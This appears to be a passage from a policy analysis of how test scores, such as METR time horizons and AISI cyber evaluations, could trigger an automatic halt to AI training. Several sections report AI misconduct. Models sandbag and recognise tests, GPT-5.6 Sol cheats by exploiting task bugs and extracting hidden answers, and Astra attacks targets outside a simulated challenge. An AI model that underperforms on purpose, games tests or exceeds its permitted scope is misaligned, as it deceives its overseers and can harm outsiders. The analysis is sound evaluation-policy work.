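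METR's January revision raised GPT-5's score by 55% and lowered the score of one version of the much older GPT-4 by 57%. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty, and calls this a natural result of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". It considers the new suite better overall. Nothing suggests that METR wanted any model to score higher or lower, and it had little reason to, since no halt depended on the result. The same choice of 73 tasks could have stopped a company's training under a self-executing halt.

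A reviser who wanted a particular result could find respectable grounds for it without saying anything false. Someone hoping to avoid a halt could cite METR's finding that reasonable alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons by as much as 35%. Someone hoping for a halt could cite ErnestScribbler's (2026) calculation, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raises horizons by 28 to 47%. On the first suite, a 4% rise would have put Opus 4.5's horizon above 5 hours.

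Technical choices can also have effects that a governing body would not expect. METR recalculated the score of Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed, and its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. With a 10-hour threshold, a model could therefore escape the halt by passing more of the easy tasks. A reviser could fix this by using one common slope for all models, which METR found predicted results on unseen tasks best, but this improvement would also change who has to stop.

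Miotti's draft treaty gives the reviser still more power. It makes an international agency responsible for adjusting both compute thresholds and lets the agency lift the moratorium if it acquires "compelling evidence" that it can build human-level AI safely. This authority makes the agency close to a body that orders halts.

### "As it stands" or "as amended"

The specimen rule does not specify a version of the test. Lawyers have long dealt with the same gap in statutes and contracts that rely on outside documents, such as fire codes or accounting standards. A static reference adopts one edition of the document, while a dynamic reference also adopts its owner's later amendments.

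Under a static reference to METR's suite of 29 January 2026, Opus 4.5's horizon stays at 320 minutes. The March correction has no legal effect, so the developer must stop because of a figure that METR has withdrawn. A dynamic reference applies the correction automatically, but it also lets a METR employee start or end a halt by changing a line of code, perhaps without thinking of the halt.

Legal systems tend to be wary of dynamic references to private standards, since they let a private body change the law without a vote. American federal regulations, for example, may incorporate only the approved edition of a publication, and an agency that wants a later edition has to adopt it separately. Some state courts have struck down statutes that adopted a private body's future standards, ruling that legislators had given away their own power. A company that writes a halt into its own policy is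 free to use either a fixed or a dynamic reference.

A static reference with a narrow power to correct errors seems the better starting point. METR's corrections of arithmetic and coding errors could take effect immediately if it published the scores before and after, but new tasks or a new type of curve would need approval from whoever adopted the rule. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because someone can present an improvement as a correction. The clause should also specify which version governs a model whose testing has already begun. If it is the version in force on the day testing started, nobody can use a revision to reverse a result they have just seen.

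### Schedules and linked scores

Drafters can keep a suite fixed between set dates and let a named body revise it on those dates, as anti-doping authorities do with their yearly list of banned substances. The schedule prevents a hurried revision in the week when a model is about to cross the threshold. It works badly if models improve too quickly between revisions. Newsroom America reports that the horizon of leading models has doubled every four months, and at that pace it grows eightfold in a year. A suite with many tasks well beyond current models in January could be saturated well before December. Miotti's yearly review conference would face a similar problem, though a limit on compute doesn't saturate.

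When a new version of a test replaces the old one, the old threshold has to be converted to the new scale. Exam boards do this by linking, which means giving both versions of an exam to the same candidates, or putting some of the same questions in both, and then working out which scores correspond. METR's January revision could be linked this way, because METR estimated scores on the new suite for 14 models that already had scores on the old one, and 102 tasks are the same in both suites.

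The translated threshold depends heavily on which models' scores are used to calculate it. Opus 4.5 scored 11% higher on the new suite, so its results translate 300 old minutes to about 332 new ones. GPT-5's results give about 465, and the average ratio for the five most recent models with both scores gives about 368. A later model at 400 minutes would trigger the halt if the threshold were 332 or 368, but not if it were 465. Opus 4.5 is the most relevant model because it is nearest to the threshold, but a translation based on one model carries over all the noise in that model's scores. A single multiplier also can't be right for the whole scale, because GPT-4 scored lower on the new suite than on the old one.

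Running both suites for an overlapping period lets people see such disagreements before they matter. The drafters must still specify what happens when the suites disagree. Opus 4.5 stops in January if the halt takes effect when either suite shows 5 hours, but continues if both must. Requiring only one is more cautious, but it makes the halt more sensitive to a fault in one suite. The overlap is possible only while the old suite still works and evaluators can still access the older models needed for the link. METR could not re-estimate some models because their developers had withdrawn them.

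### When the test stops working

A suite can also carry an expiry date, after which its scores no longer count unless the governing body renews the suite. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that every finding in an audit of an AI company should state the assumptions it depends on, and lapse automatically once an important one fails. For a halt, a condition is better than a calendar date, because nobody knows how long a suite will remain useful. For example, the suite might lapse once any model completes half of the suite's longest tasks, or once an audit finds faults in a tenth of its items.

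Expiry removes a bad test but doesn't replace it. If the halt lapses when the test suite expires, opponents of the halt on the governing body can end it by refusing to agree on a renewal. So the rule needs a fallback clause that specifies in advance what replaces the test.

Finance has a precedent in LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, which was a benchmark for the interest that big banks paid to borrow from each other. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars relied on it, and many older ones provided only for a short interruption. If the rate wasn't published, someone would call banks for quotes, and if the banks gave none, the last published rate might apply for the rest of the contract. That would have turned a variable-rate loan into a fixed-rate one, which neither side had agreed to.

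As regulators prepared to end LIBOR, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, published better terms in 2020. These specified the replacement rate, which for dollars was based on actual overnight loans, and the events that would trigger the switch to a new rate, including a finding by the regulator that LIBOR no longer represented its market. Because the new rate usually ran lower than LIBOR, the terms added a fixed margin equal to the median difference between the two over five years. An announcement by the British regulator in March 2021 fixed the margins without any need for negotiation. The margin for three-month dollar LIBOR was about 0.26 percentage points.

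A halt could copy most of this. METR's warning about scores above 16 hours resembles the regulator's finding, and the rule could name that warning, or a similar statement by an independent body, as the trigger for switching tests. The replacement suite would already have to exist, be kept private and have its own threshold. The margin is harder to copy. Five years of daily rates supply well over a thousand comparisons, while METR had 14 models. Any change in the margin also helped one side of a LIBOR contract and hurt the other, so a biased formula would have met resistance. With a halt, the developers would mostly want a higher threshold, and the people at risk would not be parties to the contract.

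The clause must also cover the case in which no valid score exists, which is quite likely. METR says that its limited capacity may lead it to skip releases, and its tracker has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it used five tasks chosen to show how far the model might speed up AI research, and said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Under the specimen rule, a model without a score counts as not having reached 16 hours, so training continues. A drafter who wants training to halt in that case has to write that training above a certain scale may proceed only with a valid score below the threshold. Developers would then have a strong reason to keep the test working, but a delay at the evaluator would stop their work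 even if their model was harmless.

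## Running the test

Once the drafters have chosen the suite and its version, an evaluator has to run it on a model, and the specimen rule doesn't specify how. At each step the evaluator, or the developer who supplies the model, makes a choice that can change the model's score, sometimes by more than the gap between that score and the threshold.

### Which checkpoint, and when

Somebody has to pick which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to test.

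The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network that the model must attack in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the original checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint, which finished 6 of 10 runs according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

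With only ten runs per checkpoint, the difference could be due to chance. If nine successes were distributed at random among the twenty runs, the two checkpoints would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 runs, while the original had failed to complete it. AISI concludes that its estimates can change meaningfully with later iterations of the same model.

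A developer that supplies an early checkpoint can get a lower score without breaking any rule. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of outside assessments that use non-public information. Even an honest developer may keep changing the model while the evaluator works, and then release a different version from the one the evaluator tested.

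### With or without safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and add separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions or answers. If a model refuses a task, the scoring software records a failure. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so a model that refuses some of them could get a shorter time horizon than an equally able model that never refuses.

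For a rule that stops training, the score without safeguards is better, because the developer's staff can remove the safeguards, and so can a thief who has copied the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that tests without safeguards are worthwhile even if attackers are extremely unlikely to get past them, because the tests help people prepare for the worst case. Counting safeguards makes more sense for a rule that stops only deployment, since customers use the model with them switched on. The evaluator would then also have to test how easily customers can defeat them.

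### The harness

The harness is the software, tools and memory that a model has during a test. Its effect can be very large, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* published scores for the same model under two harnesses on the same day:

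| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a threshold of 80%, Astra would trigger a halt at every effort setting under the Provider Adapter and at none under the Standard harness. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 and the one that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, so higher spending doesn't explain the higher score.

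The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the developer designed for its own model. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history (which developers call compaction) instead of cutting it off.

Test settings had already changed the score of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn from an incomplete record. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3%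 to 38.3%.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies. A test for a halt compares each model with a threshold, not with a rival, so it doesn't require that kind of fairness. It has to measure what the model can do when skilled people use it, and they will use the developer's memory features. But a developer facing a halt might supply a poor harness, so the evaluator should be free to try others and count the best result.

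The certifier also needs to know which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% score circulated alongside a 7.8% score for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

### Time, tokens and money

Evaluators limit how long a model may work, usually by capping its tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes. A model that reaches the cap fails the task, even if it would have succeeded an hour later.

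AISI and Irregular, a security company, raised the token caps on their hacking tests well above the usual settings. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a threshold. The larger budget cost only about $10 a run on average, and always less than $60.

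Each doubling of the budget raised the success rates AISI measured by roughly the same amount, so the evaluator has no obvious point at which to stop increasing it. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern on its simulated networks, with no plateau at the budgets tested.

Token budgets matter much less in some other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Scores rose by an average of 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and by 11.7 on FrontierMath, though they used only 12 of its problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, scores rose by 0.3 points when the budget went from 16 million tokens to 30 million. METR's suite is mostly software work, so a larger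 budget may add less to a time horizon than to a hacking score. But the programming test already had a large budget, and a tight cap could still hold a model back.

AISI uses a tight cap of 2.5 million tokens when it calculates time horizons for hacking. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. It accepts an understated figure so that it can measure horizons and compare them over time. That is reasonable for tracking a trend, but a drafter who used the same figure to trigger a halt would be relying on a deliberate underestimate.

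A dollar cap creates another difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In the official run, each model got one attempt per problem, capped at $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and all its other attempts ran out of budget.

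Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Counting every attempt, Astra solved 5 problems at least once. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Solutions to the three additional problems cost at least $363 each, so none of those attempts would have succeeded under the original $300 cap. Astra made another 172 attempts on problems that it never solved.

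Epoch calculates spending against the $300 budget at the developer's list prices (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). If the developer doubled its prices, the same model could do only half as much work within the budget, and its score could fall. This hardly matters for a mathematics leaderboard, but in a test for a halt the developer could influence the result by changing its prices. A token cap avoids this problem, although some models do more useful work per token than others.

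### How many attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* each time it tries, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of failing *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so its chance of succeeding at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The original Mythos Preview checkpoint finished 3 of its 10 network attacks, which suggests that its chance of success per attempt, *p*, is about 0.3. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

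If the trigger is "the model can complete the attack", the original checkpoint has met it, because one success is enough. If the trigger is "the model completes the attack at least half the time", the original checkpoint's 30% success rate falls short and work continues. The newer checkpoint, at 60%, meets both conditions. The first wording better suits the danger from an attacker who loses nothing by failing, since that attacker needs only one success. But without a limit on attempts, nearly every model would meet it. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts.

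"Half the time" also depends on what counts as one attempt. If the evaluator lets the original checkpoint try twice and counts the better result, its chance of success rises from 30% to 51% (1 − 0.7²), so it passes.

Allowing a second try could also greatly lengthen a time horizon. If each try succeeds about 29% of the time, at least one of two independent tries succeeds about half the time. The curve that gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes has a slope of 0.58, and on it the model has a 29% chance of success at tasks of about 22 hours. A second try would therefore raise the model's horizon from under 5 hours to well past the 16-hour threshold.

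That calculation almost certainly overstates the gain, because real attempts aren't independent. A model that averages 30% might have a 30% chance at every task, or it might always solve three tasks in ten and never the other seven. Ten attempts at each task would raise its score to 97% in the first case and leave it at 30% in the second. Astra's record on the Erdős problems falls between these cases. It solved one problem in all six attempts, two others in one attempt out of three, and most of the set not at all. To guard against flukes, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solvable by a model only if the model solves it in at least two separate runs. They report reliability, the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, separately.

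Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers within a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. A hacker soon learns whether an attack has worked, but a researcher with an unproven theory usually gets no such feedback, so a score obtained with feedback would exaggerate how much the model helps the researcher.

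### Weak elicitation and who gains from it

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. It can involve better prompts, better tools, several copies working together, or fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects cases in which evaluators badly underestimated models. Meta had reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of software attack, and Google's Project Zero team raised them to 100% and 76% by modifying the agent. On another set of hacking challenges, GPT-4o had scored up to 40%, and a different team reached 92% with the same model after five weeks' work. These models are now old, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores show that gaps of this size persist.

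The hours spent on elicitation are a poor guide to its quality. In a hacking contest that Petrov and Volkov helped run in March 2025, one team spent about 500 hours developing its agent and another spent 17, and both solved 19 of the 20 challenges. In a larger contest later that month, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62. The organisers' own three agents solved 5, 3 and 2, because their harness wasn't designed to interact with outside machines and about two-thirds of the challenges required that. An evaluator who ran only those three agents would have reported a best score of 8% instead of 32%.

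A high score on a sound test is good evidence of ability, but a low score may only show that the evaluator did a poor job. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a capability claim that doesn't report how the model's abilities were elicited is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

Under a halt rule, the developer gains from a low score. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results because it found them puzzling, and it had a commercial reason to want better ones. If a high score would have stopped training, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to leave the settings alone. Staff could keep scores low without falsifying anything, by looking hard for errors only when a score was high, or by continuing to use last year's harness because it was the approved one.

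A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test, or the model might recognise the test and hold back by itself. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tried to detect hidden ability in models that one team had trained to underperform under certain conditions. Prompting didn't reliably bring out their full ability, but training with a single correct demonstration consistently did. Ordinary models sometimes improved as well, so a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. A halt can work without that proof, because if one demonstration takes a model past the threshold, anyone who can fine-tune the model can get that performance from it.

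### What access an outside evaluator needs

An outside evaluator can rule out weak elicitation only if the developer provides more than an ordinary customer's account. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify the kinds of access that developers could give. Many of them answer a particular doubt about a low score:

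| Possible reason for a low score | Access that would help to check it |
|---|---|
| The model refused, or a filter blocked it | A version without refusal training, and the ability to switch off classifiers |
| The developer supplied a weak checkpoint | Checkpoints from various points in training |
| The prompts failed to bring out the ability | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and the model's raw reasoning |
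| The harness was poor | The system prompt, tools and agent software that the developer uses |
| The evaluator could take too few samples | Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to give each possible output |
| The developer got a higher score in private | Full internal test reports |

The evaluator also needs time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each attempt took 72 hours, as Epoch allows, a week would allow only two rounds, so an evaluator who found a fault in the harness after the first round could correct it only once.

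Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator with log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and design, and a model without refusal training would be useful to a criminal. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. They suggest their deepest level of access for cases such as when a deployment decision depends on the result, as it does with a self-executing halt.

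Even so, a determined developer could probably mislead an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues define a highest level of assurance, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but they think it is not yet feasible. Better access still makes concealment harder and leaves fewer innocent explanations for a low score.

### How much elicitation is too much

An evaluator with enough time and money may get results that no user would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which to stop. It calls going beyond the effort of a motivated bad actor "likely too conservative". Under a halt, that extra effort could stop harmless work. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, for example, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run and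 learn each time whether it was right. This helps researchers find a model's limits, but few users have an answer key. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model heavily on tasks like those in the test may also be measuring the effect of that training more than the model's original ability.

The usual approach is to match the elicitation to the people who might cause the harm. A company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) bases the resources for elicitation on those such people could command. The assessment largely endorses this but recommends that the company state the resources it assumes they have. Without that detail, two evaluators could both follow the framework and choose budgets that differ by a factor of a hundred.

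AISI describes a more concrete aid, which Irregular proposed. The evaluator divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes, and repeats the calculation at different token budgets. Cost per success should be high when the budget is so tight that the model rarely finishes, fall as the budget grows, and rise again once extra tokens only prolong attempts that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a defensible choice when the danger depends on cheap, repeated use. It's less suitable where one success would be catastrophic, because an attacker might spend far more than that to get it.

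The objection about unrealistic performance is weaker than it looks for a rule that stops training. The most important user of an unreleased model is its developer, who can fine-tune it, knows its best harness and may have a research budget far larger than Epoch's $220,000. An outside evaluator is unlikely to get better performance from the model in a few weeks than the developer can.

People also get better at using a model after the test is over. The Google DeepMind paper warns that someone may discover a new technique after wide release and show that the model needed stronger safeguards all along. A drafter can allow for this by lowering the threshold, say from 16 hours to 10, and limiting elicitation to methods people already use.

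## Settling an ambiguous result

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's tests that METR could not measure its ability reliably. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways from the same runs, and the specimen rule, which stops training at 16 hours, gives different results for them:

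| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under the specimen rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Training continues |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Training stops |
| As success | over 270 hours | Not given | Training stops |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

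How an evaluator scores cheating can decide whether a model's success rate is above or below 50%. METR has typically run each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Suppose that in eight attempts at a 16-hour task, a model succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats three times. Its success rate is 37.5% if cheating counts as failure (3 of 8), 60% if the evaluator discards those attempts (3 of 5) and 75% if cheating counts as success (6 of 8).

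METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, so a rule that adopted METR's methods would have let training continue. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model did the task. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task legitimately. Discarding the attempts avoids that problem, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success mostly measures the wrong skill, though a drafter worried about hacking might want to measure that skill too.

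The evaluator could instead repair the tasks and rerun them, but the rule would have to specify whether training continues in the meantime. A second run also gives the evaluator more discretion, because METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This was a sensible way to deal with a failed measurement, but a certifier who did the same under a self-executing halt would be replacing the test with general judgment, partly on evidence from the developer whose training was at stake.

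### Three decision rules

Once the drafters have settled how to count cheating, they still need a decision rule, which turns a score and its uncertainty into "reached" or "not reached". METR gives most horizons a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value about 95 times in 100 if its assumptions are right. Training could stop when:

- the point estimate, the single best figure, reaches 16 hours;
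- the upper bound of the interval reaches 16 hours, which means that the data don't rule out such a capable model;
- the lower bound reaches 16 hours, which means that the data do rule out a less capable one.

| Training stops when | Cheating counts as failure: 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Cheating discarded: 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
|---|---|---|
| The point estimate reaches 16 hours | Continues | Stops |
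| The upper bound reaches 16 hours | Stops | Stops |
| The lower bound reaches 16 hours | Continues | Continues |

Under either rule based on a bound, the outcome is the same whether METR counts the cheating attempts as failures or discards them. The scoring dispute affects the outcome only if the rule uses the point estimate.

Using a bound instead of the point estimate changes the effective threshold a lot. If another model's interval had the same proportions as the one around 11.3 hours, the upper-bound rule would stop its training at a point estimate of about 4.5 hours, while the lower-bound rule would not stop it until about 36 hours. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used for Sol, had no task longer than 30 hours, so a halt that fixed that suite as its test and used the lower bound would hardly ever take effect.

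The upper-bound rule can stop models that experts consider safe. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. With a threshold of 300 minutes, the upper-bound rule would still have stopped its training. The lower-bound rule protects developers from this kind of mistake, much as decision limits in doping tests protect athletes from measurement error. The choice of rule also matters for other measures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate would not settle whether a threshold of 2 had been crossed.

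An interval covers only the errors included in its calculation. METR treats human task times as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error in the times, as large as the usual differences between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put Sol's lowest estimate anywhere from about 5 to 26 hours. Fithian suggests interpreting time horizons together with diagnostic plots, which help readers judge whether the horizon is a valid measure. This is good advice for researchers, but a rule that let certifiers act on the plots would give them more discretion. Drafters can at least specify which sources of error the interval must include.

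### False halts and missed halts

A false halt stops training before the model has reached the threshold, and a missed halt lets training continue after it has. For a model just short of 16 hours, the point-estimate rule produces a false halt about half the time, the lower-bound rule about 2.5% of the time and the upper-bound rule about 97.5% of the time. For a model just past 16 hours, the chances of a missed halt are about half, 97.5% and 2.5% respectively. Changing the decision rule therefore makes one mistake less likely but the other more likely, so the evaluator needs a better test to reduce both.

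The usual way to choose between two possible mistakes is to compare their expected costs. The expected cost of a mistake is its probability times what it would cost if it happened. Let *p* be the probability that the model has really reached the threshold, *M* the cost of a missed halt and *F* the cost of a false one. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Stopping is cheaper when

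*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Training should stop once *p* passes one half if the two mistakes are equally harmful, or once it passes one tenth if a missed halt is nine times as harmful as the other mistake.

Applying this to Sol requires a further assumption, because a confidence interval does not by itself give a probability. If the uncertainty on each side of METR's point estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 11.3-hour estimate implies about a 30% chance that the true horizon is at least 16 hours. Stopping would then be right if a missed halt is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false one. The 71-hour estimate implies a chance of about 96%, so continuing would be right only if a false halt is over 20 times as bad as a missed one.

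On the same assumption, each decision rule implies a judgment about how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other. The point-estimate rule implies that they are equally bad. The upper-bound rule stops training whenever *p* is above 2.5%, which is right if a missed halt is 39 times as bad as a false one. The lower-bound rule stops training only when *p* is above 97.5%, which is right if a false halt is 39 times as bad as a missed one. The figure of 39 comes from the 95% interval, which scientists conventionally use for research findings. A 90% interval would give 19. A drafter who copies the convention therefore also chooses how to weigh the two mistakes, perhaps without noticing.

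Testing can't determine those costs. Suppose two officials accept the 30% figure and agree that a false halt would waste $2 billion. They should stop training if a missed halt would cost more than about $4.7 billion. They also agree that the worst disaster would cost $10 trillion, but one thinks a missed halt would raise its probability by 1 in 1,000 and the other by 1 in 10,000. The first therefore puts the cost of a missed halt at $10 billion and would stop, while the second puts it at $1 billion and would continue. More test runs wouldn't settle their disagreement, since both already accept the result.

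They would also have to decide whose losses to count. Most of the losses from a false halt fall on the developer, its investors and the customers who wait longer for a useful product. A missed halt could harm people who never used the model. Someone has to put a value on lives, delayed medical research and the chance that a less careful rival takes the lead, and those values are policy judgments even when they are part of a precise-looking formula.

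The formula also gives the same weight to every missed halt, although continuing to train a 17-hour model is probably much less dangerous than continuing with one that can do a year's work. Sol's upper bound of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, mostly reflects the lack of usable data on long tasks, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by the harm from a disaster as if it described the model.

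### When graders disagree

A human or an AI model has to grade open-ended tasks, and models can't yet adequately replace people on some of them. Newsroom America describes a METR test in which models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how graders can disagree about small points. In a test of whether Astra got a user's confirmation before acting, a second model monitored Astra's actions, and OpenAI compared its verdicts with a grader's. The two sometimes disagreed about which file operation required confirmation. When OpenAI reviewed the monitor's misses by hand, it attributed most of them to such mismatches and not to hidden reasoning by Astra. In another comparison from the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Astra mostly because of two cases that had confused the monitor. One difficulty was whether saving a draft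 counted as the upload or renaming that needed confirmation, which is another example of open texture, though on a much smaller question than what "a model" means.

A halt needs a rule for such disputes because a few answers can decide the result. Suppose a model makes twenty attempts at 16-hour tasks. Two graders both pass nine of the answers, and only one of them passes another three. The model scores 45% if both graders must agree, 52.5% if a split earns half a mark and 60% if one pass is enough. Training continues only under the first method. The drafters could appoint a third grader to settle each split, but someone would have to choose that grader. None of the graders should know the running total, because whoever marks the last disputed answer may then decide whether training should stop instead of whether the answer is right.

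### Faults found after the run

OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September. Nineteen days later it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. A similar mistake under a self-executing halt could stop a developer's work for nineteen days without cause, or let training continue for that long after the model had reached the threshold.

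Corrections are harder to handle when people choose which tasks to check after seeing the result. Suppose a model solves five of ten long tasks, just enough to stop training. The developer then shows that one of the solved tasks was faulty, which leaves four successes out of nine, or 44%, and training resumes. If someone had found a fault in one of the failed tasks instead, the score would have been five out of nine, or 56%. The developer will look for faults among the successes and a campaigner will look among the failures, and both may find real ones because large suites usually contain some.

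An auditor who checks every task, or a random sample, without knowing which ones the model passed would avoid this bias. The rule also needs a deadline for corrections, because a halt is never secure if anyone can reopen the result at any time. It should still allow some corrections, since a result that nobody can correct may be final and wrong, like the ruling of Hart's mistaken scorer. A drafter might allow 30 days for corrections in either direction and apply later discoveries only to the next model.

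Models can also interfere with the scoring. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the probability of cheating on one benchmark ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. A clause on cheating would therefore affect some developers far more than others.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would with real users. According to 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on AI risk, safety testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested "around half the time". It also says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

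OpenAI's system card mostly supports the first claim. Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage in six environments. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. At a lower setting the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks based on its employees' real requests, and the rate in those was 9.6%. So "half the time" is accurate for Apollo's tests at maximum reasoning effort, and it counts only awareness that Astra expressed in writing.

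Apollo's conclusion was narrower than the one 80,000 Hours reports. Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", meaning whether the model's aims and behaviour are what its developer intends. It cited the high rate of test awareness and the short time it had. This conclusion applies only to Apollo's tests, not to all the evidence on Astra's safety. OpenAI, which had designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, said its own tests made it confident in releasing the model, because Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. But being better than its predecessor doesn't make a model safe, and OpenAI acknowledges that test awareness limits what its results show.

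Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI doesn't know how much Astra's suspicion that the environment was fake affected its actions. AISI says the result is notably weaker evidence of what Astra would do outside the test if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is fake.

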